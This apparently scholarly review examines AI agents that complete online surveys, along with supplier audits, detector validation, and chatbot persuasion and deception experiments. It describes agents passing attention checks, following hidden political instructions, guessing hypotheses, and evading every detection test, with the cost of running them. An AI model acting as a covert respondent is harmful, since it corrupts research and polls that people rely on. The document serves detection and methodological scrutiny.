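An AI agent respondent is software that uses a language model to complete a whole survey with little or no human input. A person who asks a chatbot for help still takes part only once, but someone with several accounts could use agents to complete the same study many times. Some researchers have run agents through surveys to test whether the agents pass the usual checks. Others have bought samples from suppliers and estimated how many of the respondents were agents. Since late 2025, researchers have argued over how worried they should be, given that agents can pass the checks but audits find few of them.

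### What agents can do

The best-known demonstration is Westwood (2025), *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, which tested an agent running on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Westwood repeated each main experiment 300 times, giving the agent a new invented American identity each time, and collected 43,800 answers to 139 questions. On 20 standard attention checks, the agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. It also passed every trap question about impossible feats.

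The AI agent's answers fitted the invented people it played. Those in the lowest income bracket reported an average rent of $591 a month, and those in the highest reported $2,154. Those with a postgraduate degree named 95.5 percent of state capitals correctly, and those who hadn't finished high school named 30 percent. However, Westwood didn't compare the answers with a large human sample, and he thinks the overall score on state capitals, 74.8 percent, is too high for typical people.

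Agents can also follow a political instruction. When told to avoid anything negative about China, the agent named China as America's main military rival in 11.7 percent of trials, compared with 86.3 percent without the instruction. Westwood also calculated how many partisan agents it would have taken to change the apparent leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Changing the leader would have taken between 10 and 52 agents, depending on the poll, and pushing the new leader's advantage outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97.

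He did not put agents into any of these polls. The numbers of responses needed are small because the race was close. A candidate who leads by one point among 1,600 people is ahead by 16 people, so 17 extra responses for the opponent would reverse the lead. Reversing a 10-point lead would take 161.

A greater worry for experiments is that agents may guess the hypothesis and give answers that support it. Westwood gave his agent a well-known experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack a democracy. The agent supported a strike in 57 percent of trials when the target was not a democracy and in 23 percent when it was. That gap of 34 points compares with 9 points among people in a 2019 replication. By the earlier formula for obliging participants, a sample with 5 percent of such agents would show a gap of a little over 10 points. The distortion depends on the study, however, and in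 a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent exaggerated the effect by only 3 points.

To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without filling in a live survey page, although he documents a complete run in Qualtrics' survey software. The agent had no account with a supplier and didn't need an invitation. His results are strong evidence that a coherent set of answers no longer proves a person gave them. They don't show how many respondents are agents, and he doesn't claim that agents dominate online panels.

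Other agents are less polished but need little technical skill to run. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine publicly available set-ups through one survey, 40 times each, in January and February 2026. They compared the results with answers from 3,242 people on Prolific. Every set-up failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine. The agents' free-text answers differed from people's much more than their timing or ratings did. This is a difference between group averages, so it doesn't show how often free text would identify a single agent.

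### Two audits of suppliers

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the audit of ten suppliers that found better human answers on panels with their own members, also checked its 5,200 respondents, in 13 samples, for agents. The main test, which looked for signs of automated software rather than odd answers, flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents on MTurk and at most 1 percent on every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports totals of about 16 percent of 400 responses on MTurk and under 1 percent of about 4,800 responses elsewhere.

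Even on MTurk, AI agents may have produced few of the flagged responses. Andrew Gordon, who led the audit, told Retraction Watch that these responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When his team ran AI agents through the same survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon therefore suspects that the flagged responses came from simple scripted bots, which have existed for decades. The audit used participants with high approval ratings, so it is weaker evidence about new participants.

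Zhang and colleagues audited seven platforms with the five best of their 12 tests, flagging anyone who failed at least one, and found much higher rates. The most effective test was based on how respondents typed.

| Source | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
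| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The samples are small. Cint's 11.8 percent is nine people, and Prolific's rate does not differ significantly from the in-person group's. The in-person group also worked in front of research assistants, while people at home could paste in text or look up answers, and so fail a test despite being human.

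The tests in this audit probably caught a mixture of agents, people using chatbots and people behaving oddly, which would explain why its lowest rate is six times the highest non-MTurk rate in the other audit. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) therefore go too far in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary published alongside the study, when they read the 6 to 41 percent as the share of AI bots on each platform. The figures are a little older than their October 2026 publication suggests, because the same range had appeared in a preprint.

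The flagged respondents changed one result, whether or not they were AI agents. Zhang and colleagues asked all participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed flagged responses from both groups, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This question was particularly likely to separate the groups because people who use AI on surveys have a reason to call it ethical.

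### Why the detected share is a lower bound

A detector's results depend on how many agents it catches and how many people it wrongly flags:

flagged share = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Here a is the true share of agents in the sample, s is the share of agents that the detector catches, and f is the share of people it flags by mistake. If the detector flags 1 percent of respondents and none of them are people, the true share of agents is 1 percent when it catches every agent, 2 percent when it catches half of them, and 10 percent when it catches a tenth.

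Researchers can measure s, the share of agents that a check flags, only for agents they have. For an untested agent, s could be zero, and any number of such agents could then be in the sample without raising the flagged share. After subtracting false positives, the analyst can therefore estimate a minimum share of agents in the sample, but not a maximum.

Even the minimum share of agents in Zhang and colleagues' Prolific sample is uncertain. Six percent of respondents failed the tests. If people working at home fail as often as people tested in person, 2.4 percent of the time, then at least (6 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4), or 3.7 percent, of respondents were agents. The minimum is zero if 6 percent of people working at home would fail.

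Prolific made the detector used in the ten-supplier audit. According to Retraction Watch, it caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and passed all 124 completed by people. The agents were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and one built by Prolific, with 25 runs each. If these were 125 independent tests, we could be 95 percent confident that the detector catches at least 97.6 percent of agents like these. But runs of the same agent are likely to resemble each other. If we count each agent as one test, catching all five is compatible with missing up to 45 percent of the kinds of agent in use.

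Even that calculation assumes that the five agents were a random sample of all those in use. Four were mainstream products, which a person trying to cheat has good reason to avoid. According to *Authenticity checks*, Prolific's account of the validation (Gordon, 2026), the company's engineers designed the fifth to avoid detection, but they were colleagues of the people who built the detector.

The human sample in the validation could have included agents. Gordon recruited people through Prolific and chose those with the highest approval ratings, to be confident that they were human. If the detector had missed an agent among them, the validation would have counted it as a person correctly passed. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing people in person. False positives are not a serious worry for Prolific's detector, though. It flagged under 1 percent of about 4,800 respondents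 outside MTurk, so it can hardly be flagging a much larger share of real people.

Gordon also tried other checks on the same agents and people:

| Check | Agents caught | People passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's detector | 100% | 100% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 93% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 71% |
| Consistency between answers | 30% | 85% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 86% |
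| Questions few people can answer | 47% | 69% |

The illusions caught every agent but would be a poor basis for excluding participants. In a sample of 1,000 that included 10 agents, they would flag all 10 agents and about 287 people, so only about 3 percent of those flagged would be agents.

Other studies got quite different results from similar checks. Questions that few people can answer did worst in Prolific's test, but a version with several parts was among the five best checks in Zhang and colleagues' study. reCAPTCHA, a Google service that scores how human a visitor seems, caught 96 percent of agents in Gordon's study. Using a more lenient cut-off, Rilla and colleagues found that it caught two of their nine agent set-ups on every run and never caught three others. A catch rate therefore applies only to the version of the check and the agents that were tested.

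In the most informative validation, Zhang and colleagues invited independent experts to create agents that would complete their survey undetected. Six agents came from experts who knew nothing about the tests, and the tests detected all of them. A seventh came from a designer who knew every test and could practise on the survey, and the tests never detected it. The designer didn't try to get past reCAPTCHA, however, because that would have violated web browsers' terms and conditions. The seventh agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that large numbers of undetected agents are unlikely for now. That conclusion depends on cheats not knowing the tests and not having a cheaper way to pass them.

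### The dispute over agents on Prolific

In a February 2026 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), four psychologists at Utrecht University suggested that agents had already reached Prolific (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026, *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*). They examined data from 39 participants in a task that measures how fast people respond to a target after a cue. Human reaction times usually include some very slow ones, vary more in conditions where people are slower, and resemble the times just before them. Several participants' data lacked at least one of these patterns and looked more like data the team had simulated. The psychologists did not compare the participants' data with data from people who had done such a task under supervision.

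Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied in PNAS that contamination by AI was "real and substantial". According to Zhang and colleagues, the evidence for this was an audit of one platform, based on typing speed and pasting. A person using a chatbot could produce the same signs as an agent. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* reports that Westwood and Frederick projected that contamination of 4.4 percent would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points.

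That later study has more direct evidence on chatbot use. It linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 of their Prolific submissions, and found that they had used ChatGPT's help in 1 percent of the submissions. The figure excludes other chatbots, which most of these people also used. It also averages across all kinds of studies, so it doesn't contradict higher estimates for surveys with open questions.

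Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the Utrecht data alongside data from a similar offline task and concluded that unusual reaction times don't imply bots. Chetverikov added that building a bot for a single task wouldn't be profitable. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the Utrecht team conceded that their markers could not show that bots were present. They kept their general warning and supported it with videos in which bots made through prompting alone completed three standard tasks. The videos weaken the argument about profitability, but they show only what bots can do, and the claim about Prolific's participants no longer has evidence behind it.

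Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) gave a broader response in *Reply to Westwood*, which they submitted to PNAS in February and published themselves after the journal rejected it in May. They distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a managed panel without human involvement. They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey it has been given. To last in a panel, an agent would also need an account with a credible history and would have to get past checks that compare its behaviour across many studies. They say nobody in this exchange had tested whether agents could do that.

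Their distinction is sound, but both sides have interests and both have withheld something. Gordon, a co-author of the reply, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise it. Prolific also funded the ten-supplier audit, and two of the audit's authors are its employees. The academics on the audit told Retraction Watch that the company hadn't paid them. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on the audit. He objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't made its detector available to outside researchers, so they can't verify the findings. Customers can switch the detector on for their own studies, but that doesn't let them test it against new agents.

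Westwood published the code that generates answers but withheld the scripts that enter them into a live survey, to prevent misuse. Rothschild and colleagues' complaint that he withheld his code is therefore only partly right. The precaution is reasonable, but it keeps other researchers from easily running his complete agent against their detectors. Zhang and colleagues did adapt his instructions for commercial agents, and their tests caught every run in which the agent worked alone.

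Prolific has since used the audit in its marketing. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter from the company's chief executive, cites it for the claim that, when researchers set a high bar for quality, a good respondent costs $8.26 on panels like Prolific's and $74.43 on marketplaces. The audit's finding that agents are rare outside MTurk is plausible despite Prolific's interest in the result, but it would be more convincing if someone with no stake repeated the audit with a detector that outsiders could examine.

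### Getting an agent into a panel

A rough calculation shows why it matters whether agents can last in a panel as well as pass a survey. Suppose a platform has 200,000 active members and invites people at random. Agents would need to hold roughly 1,200 to 6,300 accounts, or 0.6 to 3.1 percent of the total, for 10 to 52 of them to end up in a poll of about 1,600 people. If each account needs its own verified identity, that is a large operation. Fewer accounts might be enough where places go to whoever responds first.

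Suppliers try to make those accounts hard to get. CloudResearch requires Connect participants to provide government identification and a matching selfie, then monitors their devices and behaviour. Verasight, an American panel company, asks for a phone number from a major carrier, matches people to public records and checks that they keep answering from the same place. Zhang and colleagues examined enrolment on platforms with low failure rates, such as Prolific, and concluded that it seems to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

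Identity checks are less useful against a real member who lets an agent complete surveys. That person has a genuine face, address and history, and needs only one account. Tchernichovski and Jacoby think the people deploying agents now are participants like this, trying to earn a few dollars. Thousands of people could do it without the coordination that platforms look for.

Some of these agents would be profitable to run, but not all. Westwood estimates that his agent costs about $0.05 per survey, while a survey typically pays $1.50. Rilla and colleagues tested nine set-ups, all of which failed at least one check. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only the electricity, and the other six cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. The agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught would have lost more than $5 per survey. Its running cost would have to fall about sixfold to break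 even, and Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that the cost of AI agents has been falling fast.

Recruitment by invitation gives more protection. *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) argues that the threat is much greater when an AI can opt into a sample than when researchers select people in advance. Nobody can create accounts on a probability panel and wait for surveys, though a member could still have an agent complete them. Face-to-face interviews almost remove the problem.

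Platforms' promises are harder to evaluate. According to Bradley, Prolific offers to refund twice the cost of a response if an AI agent is found in a study. The guarantee doesn't cover undetected agents, which should worry researchers most. A contest that CloudResearch planned with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would be more informative. Slides from Quirk's (2026), a market research publisher and conference organiser, describe a blind test in which outsiders submit agents and detectors. Each agent completes 500 surveys alongside 500 real people, and MIT keeps the record of which respondents are agents. Detectors lose points for flagging people as well as for missing agents. The human participants come from Connect, so the test still relies on one supplier's identity checks.

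Stricter verification also changes who takes part. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that undocumented workers and political minorities are among those most likely to refuse biometric checks. Honest people may refuse too, as they did when Pew asked for names and addresses. A persuasion study that requires a face scan may therefore get fewer agents but also lose people who distrust institutions or technology, and those people may well respond differently to a chatbot.

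For an online experiment on AI, a sensible compromise is to use a supplier that verifies identity once and keeps the documents to itself, and to add several different tests before random assignment. Researchers should first try the tests on people in person to learn how often real participants fail. They should also vary the tests between studies and avoid publishing them in advance, since the one agent that escaped detection came from a designer who knew all the tests. Researchers can still preregister the study, because a time-stamped plan can stay private until data collection ends.

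## Persuasion experiments with online samples

Four projects that tested political persuasion by chatbots recruited participants through crowdwork platforms, mainly Prolific. In all four, participants moved towards the position the chatbot argued for.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, a collaboration between several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team recruited adults in the United Kingdom who were fluent in English and excluded anyone who failed a writing test before the treatment. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, exchanged between 2 and 10 messages with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The conversations covered 707 issues in all. On average, participants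 moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,306 Americans from Prolific and CloudResearch Connect talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in late August and early September 2024. Participants' preferences moved by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The paper also reports experiments on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics (501 people) and on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

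*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments on Prolific, with 12,988 participants in August 2025 and 6,157 in November. The chatbots argued about raising the American minimum wage or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether chatbots could get British adults to sign real petitions. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

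| Experiments | Country and supplier | Responses analysed | Dropout | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK, Prolific | 76,977 | 1.7% to 3.5% | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | US, Prolific and Connect | 2,306 | 6.1% | About 3 points on a 100-point scale |
| Chen and colleagues | US, Prolific | 19,145 | Reported in the appendix | 20.3 and 13.6 percentage points more people on the chatbot's side (first experiment) |
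| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK, Prolific | 17,950 | 4.0% and 2.9% | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signing |

The effects in the last column are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the projects. Effects also vary widely by topic. Chatbots changed the voting intentions of about 2 percent of Americans, compared with about 10 percent of Canadians and Poles who had not supported the chatbot's candidate. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that further arguments made little difference. They add that the American chatbot was also trying to discourage people who opposed its candidate from voting, which may have muddled its message. Differences this large between topics could easily hide a moderate error caused by the choice of supplier.

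### Responses and people

In February 2026, *Science* corrected the paper on the 707 issues. The 76,977 are responses, from a smaller number of people. The preprint had called them participants, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) had announced "nearly 77,000 UK participants". Prolific's case study of a British persuasion project with more than 76,000 participants, described in the first section, is probably about the same experiments, in which case its figure also counts responses.

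The total is the sum of three experiments with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 responses. If nobody entered the same experiment twice, at least 29,560 people took part, and people taking part in more than one experiment matters only when the researchers pool the results.

Even then, the overlap in participants has a limited effect on the pooled results. Suppose the overlap was as large as possible, each person's results had a correlation of 0.5 across experiments, and everyone was in the same group each time. By the design-effect formula, the pooled standard errors should then be about 1.4 times as large. One of the main pooled results is that a model trained with ten times as much computing power is 1.59 points more persuasive, with a 95 percent interval from 1.07 to 2.13. That interval would widen to roughly 0.9 to 2.3, which still excludes zero. The real correction should be smaller, since each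 experiment assigned people to groups again.

A bigger concern is that returning participants may respond differently. They may recognise the set-up, guess that the chatbot will argue with them, and either resist or go along with it. They may also still hold an opinion that the previous chatbot gave them. Asking for their opinion before each conversation accounts for any such shift in where they start, but not for a change in how they react to the chatbot.

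Hackenburg and colleagues reported 17,950 responses from 14,779 people across their two petition experiments, which allows a rough estimate of how common repeat participation is. If nobody entered the same experiment twice, 3,171 people took part in both. They would make up 32 percent of the participants in the second experiment, whose sample the researchers describe as new. Everyone was debriefed after the first experiment, in September 2025, so these people had probably learned its purpose six months before the second.

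The second experiment raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. The effect on newcomers was about 23 points if returning participants responded half as strongly as newcomers, and about 15 if they responded twice as strongly. In both cases chatbots got people to sign, but the size of the effect is less certain than the published interval suggests. Researchers could resolve this uncertainty by repeating the analysis with first-time participants only.

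This problem will recur in large experiments that recruit from one platform. A team that needs tens of thousands of people from one country within a few months may have to choose between readmitting earlier participants and accepting newcomers with little experience of studies. Either choice is defensible if the paper reports how many of each took part.

### Dropout

Few people left these experiments after random assignment. In the 707-issue project, dropout ranged from 1.72 to 3.53 percent, depending on the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that dropout differed between conditions, so they reran their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion. The main results hardly changed. Even if 3.53 percent of people left and would have moved 20 points away from the chatbot's position, an average effect of 9.4 points would fall to about 8.4.

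In the American election experiment, 2,457 people completed the pre-conversation questions and 2,306 finished. Lin and colleagues found no sign that dropout depended on which candidate the chatbot supported. One of *Nature*'s reviewers asked at what point people had left, since those who carry on talking may be the ones who get on well with chatbots. The researchers couldn't tell, because their software saved only complete conversations. Partial conversations would have shown whether people left before the chatbot made an argument or after reading one they disliked.

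Hackenburg and colleagues assigned 8,412 people to groups in their first petition experiment. Of these, 339 didn't finish and 73 were excluded for failing an attention check, leaving exactly the planned 8,000. In the second experiment, they assigned 10,317, lost 301 and excluded 66. These losses came after assignment, but were too few to matter much. Suppose the first experiment lost the same share of people from each group, and that everyone lost from the control group would have signed the petition but no one lost from the treatment group would have. The effect would still be about 7 percentage points, compared with the reported 12.8.

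Dropout is low partly because researchers pay participants on completion, which keeps people from closing the window before the end. This protects the comparison between groups but makes the experiment less like encountering a political chatbot in daily life.

### Whether the effects last

Crowdwork platforms make it easy to invite the same people back. Lin and colleagues did so an average of 41 days after the American conversations, and 1,936 of the 2,306 participants (84 percent) returned. Neither the candidate nor the topic of the conversation predicted who came back. About a third of the original effect remained at the follow-up.

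The missing 16 percent leave some uncertainty. If the conversation initially moved them as much as everyone else, and 34 percent of the effect remained among those who returned, then the average remaining across everyone would be between 29 percent (if the missing people kept none of the effect) and 45 percent (if they kept all of it). Much of the effect faded in either case, but some lasted through several weeks of a presidential campaign.

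The British results are similar. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, depending on the conversation, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained one month after participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation, so their larger figures are for the effect at its peak.

These follow-ups took place on the same platforms as the original conversations. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it to seem consistent, which would make the effect look more durable than it was. A follow-up that looked like an unrelated survey from a different researcher would reduce that risk.

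### Participants paid to pay attention

The main objection to these experiments is that they pay people to attend to an AI they might otherwise ignore. A reviewer of the paper by Lin and colleagues raised it in comments that *Nature* published with the paper. The reviewer wrote that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments, while real voters are distracted, cynical or reluctant. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, who study political communication, have raised the same objection.

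Lin and colleagues largely agreed. They added to the paper that getting voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot would be a major challenge, especially the other side's supporters, whose views had shifted the most. They also accepted that people who join survey panels and choose studies about AI may be easier for an AI to persuade.

In partial defence, Hackenburg and colleagues report that their participants could stop after two turns and still collect the full fee, but continued for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. This is decent evidence that people don't mind continuing a political conversation with a chatbot once they have started, but much weaker evidence that they would start one without being paid. They also say in their discussion section that it is unclear whether people would keep up such demanding conversations outside a survey.

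The objection concerns what the experiments measure, and a simple formula separates the two quantities involved:

effect on a population = (share who have the conversation) × (average effect on those who have it)

The experiments estimate an average effect for people who agree to take part in a paid study. If 5 percent of voters had a conversation that moved them by 9.4 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.47 points, ignoring any effect those voters then had on their friends. The experiments provide almost no evidence about whether the share of voters who would have such a conversation is 0.5, 5 or 50 percent.

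The people who chose to talk to a political chatbot would also differ from the average Prolific member, so the second factor could change as well. Lin and colleagues found that people who were more involved in politics were persuaded less, and people who trusted AI were persuaded more. Volunteers for a political chatbot would probably have more of both traits, so it is hard to guess whether they would be easier or harder to persuade than the paid participants. Older people also seemed to be persuaded less, so a young sample might overstate the average effect.

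After another reviewer asked about familiarity with AI, the team added a question on regular use of language models to the Canadian and Polish experiments. In Canada, regular users seemed to be persuaded somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The Polish data showed no sign of a difference. The researchers conclude that familiarity was not a key influence. That may be right, but the Canadian estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points.

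The effect was still statistically significant among people with little trust in AI and among those highly involved in politics, which weakens the objection. Since even sceptics shifted their views once they had the conversation, the greater obstacle for a campaign would probably be getting people to talk to the chatbot at all.

People's beliefs about the chatbot could also change the effect. According to a press summary of the election experiments (Nature Asia, 2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But in the methods text they quoted to reviewers, the researchers wrote that they told participants the AI was neutral and the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. Someone who opened a chatbot on a candidate's website would know it wasn't neutral, and might be more on guard.

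### How often people would need to talk to it

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a 30- to 60-second campaign video about immigration and had others talk to a chatbot. The video raised the share of people on its side by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Participants had to sit through whichever they were assigned, but a campaign's audience can skip either, and a conversation requires them to reply. The chatbot would therefore persuade more people than the video only if they were more than about two thirds (13.5/20.3) as likely to have the conversation as to watch the video.

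The threshold for written messages is nearly the same in the British data. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and that the difference was 52 percent for GPT-4.5. To match the message's total effect, a conversation would therefore need at least 71 percent of the message's audience for GPT-4o and 66 percent for GPT-4.5. A stranger's chatbot seems unlikely to reach that share, because reading a short message takes so little effort. An assistant that people already consult every day seems more likely to reach it, because they would start the conversation themselves.

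An experiment could measure the missing share directly. Researchers could pay panel members to take two ordinary surveys and, between the surveys, offer a random half of them a political chatbot without paying them to use it. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't would give the effect of making the chatbot available. Dividing that by the share who used it, as in the correction for contamination, would give the effect on users. If only 5 percent used it, a 9.4-point effect on users would become a 0.47-point effect across everyone offered it, which would take 400 times as many people to detect. A probability panel would be the natural choice for this test, but it might be too expensive or too small at that sample size.

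### From opinions to actions

Moving a slider takes little effort, so a participant can please the researchers by moving it a few points. Signing took more effort in the petition experiments, because participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive messages from the organisation and click to sign. They could stop at any point, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted only those who completed every step.

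Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People in the first experiment also gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They clicked a button slightly more often to raise money for it, but that result was no longer significant after the researchers excluded a petition about child poverty. The signatures are good evidence that the effect goes beyond polite answers on a scale. The researchers acknowledge that the objection about paid attention still applies, because people signed during a study that paid them about £12 an hour.

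The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that findings about opinions may generalise poorly to behaviour.

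The correlations alone are weak support for this because they are based on so few conditions. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, and noise in each condition's estimate would pull both correlations towards zero. The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions in both experiments, but in the second it was the least effective of the eight at getting signatures (16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all of them).

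Opinions changed mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. An experiment on a platform with unusually many people who care about trees and child poverty will therefore tend to overstate how many signatures a chatbot can collect and understate how many opinions it can change. Weighting by prior support could help correct both estimates.

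### Comparing one model with another

Many of the problems above affect every model in an experiment in much the same way. Suppose model A moves attentive people by 10 points and model B by 8. If a fifth of the sample isn't reading, the measured effects are 8 and 6.4. Both are too small, but A's effect is still 25 percent larger than B's. A company can therefore learn a good deal from a flawed sample about whether its new model is more persuasive than its last one, as long as it tests both models at the same time and randomly assigns people from that sample to one or the other.

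Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of this stability. In both of their experiments, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models were in the middle, and xAI's Grok 4 was last. Grok 4 was the only model in both experiments. On immigration, it moved 18.8 percent of people in the first experiment and 12.0 percent in the second, where models argued both for and against the policy and always opposed the participant's existing view. Its effect fell by more than a third, but it still ranked last. The ranking didn't hold on every issue, since Grok 4 slightly outperformed GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage in the first experiment. Both samples also came from Prolific, so a national sample might rank the models differently.

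The ranking of models by persuasiveness can change with the sample if some models work better on certain kinds of people. Suppose model A moves people who trust AI by 14 points and everyone else by 4, while model B moves the same groups by 10 and 8. In a sample where 70 percent trust AI, the average effect is 11 points for A and 9.4 for B, but in a population where 30 percent do, it is 7 for A and 8.6 for B. Researchers can check for this by comparing the models separately among people with high and low trust, although detecting such differences takes a much larger sample than estimating an average effect.

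Comparisons across experiments are riskier, even on the same platform. A fault in the survey made the minimum wage video appear as a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from an earlier Prolific study, in which a video had moved 9.7 percent of people. The two samples differed only slightly on ten measured traits, but when the researchers adjusted the estimate to match the new sample, it fell to 5.9 percent. Its standard error also halved, although reweighting normally makes an estimate less precise, so the two figures probably differ in more than the mix of people. The chatbots' effect of 13.6 percentage points was larger than both, but how much larger depends heavily on which figure one uses.

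Findings about prompts have not carried over well either. In the 707-issue project, telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. Chen and colleagues used the same prompt and found no overall advantage. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. The sample is only one possible explanation, because the country, issues and models all differed from those in the British experiments. The variation between models also makes the sample a less likely explanation.

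Recruitment matters most when a study compares groups of participants. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 26.2 percent of people when it argued for the two liberal policies and 11.8 percent when it argued against them. The first group had opposed the policies and the second had supported them, so the difference could arise because chatbots make better liberal arguments or because conservatives who join Prolific are unusually open to persuasion. The researchers list selection on Prolific as one possible explanation, and the experiment can't rule it out.

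## Experiments in which an AI deceives participants

A persuasion experiment can still work if participants know that the chatbot will argue with them, but a deception experiment usually fails if they know how it will deceive them. Someone who knows that an assistant has instructions to recommend the worse phone contract won't trust its advice, and someone who knows that a chat partner is software can't mistake it for a person. Researchers therefore have to hide something until the end, such as the study's purpose, that some of the advice is false, or whether the chat partner is human.

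Deceiving participants is hard on a crowdwork platform. Many members take several studies a week, and some of those studies end with a debriefing that reveals a deception, so regular participants learn to expect one. Many now expect AI as well. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had people in the UK play a bidding game on Prolific. Of those who were truthfully told they were playing against a person, 61.4 percent guessed afterwards that their opponent had been an AI.

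### How suspicion changes a result

Suspicion here means a participant's belief, right or wrong, that the researchers are hiding something about the study. People are wary of salespeople and strangers in ordinary life, and a good experiment should capture that wariness. The problem is the extra suspicion people feel because they know they are in an experiment.

Suppose an assistant's bad advice raises the share of people who pick the worse phone contract from 30 to 50 percent among those who trust it. If 40 percent of the sample suspects a trick and ignores the assistant, the measured effect is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points instead of 20. If the suspicious participants instead go against the advice, and only 10 percent of them pick the worse contract, the effect falls to 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 points.

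When the task is to spot the AI, suspicion can make participants look more perceptive than they are. Suppose unsuspicious participants label 40 percent of chatbots and 20 percent of people as AI. If half the sample expects a trick and always answers "AI", those figures rise to 70 and 60 percent. Participants catch more chatbots but are worse at telling them from people. In Ferraz and Houf's game, which showed a similar pattern, participants identified 90 percent of the AI opponents but also labeled 67 percent of the human ones as AI.

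Excluding suspicious participants can make an AI seem better at deceiving people than it is. Clumsy lies make people suspicious, so dropping everyone who saw through the AI removes the cases in which its deception failed. It is better to ask all participants, including those who had a human partner or an honest assistant, about their suspicions after the last outcome is measured, and to report the answers for each group.

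### False advice from Claude and from paid humans

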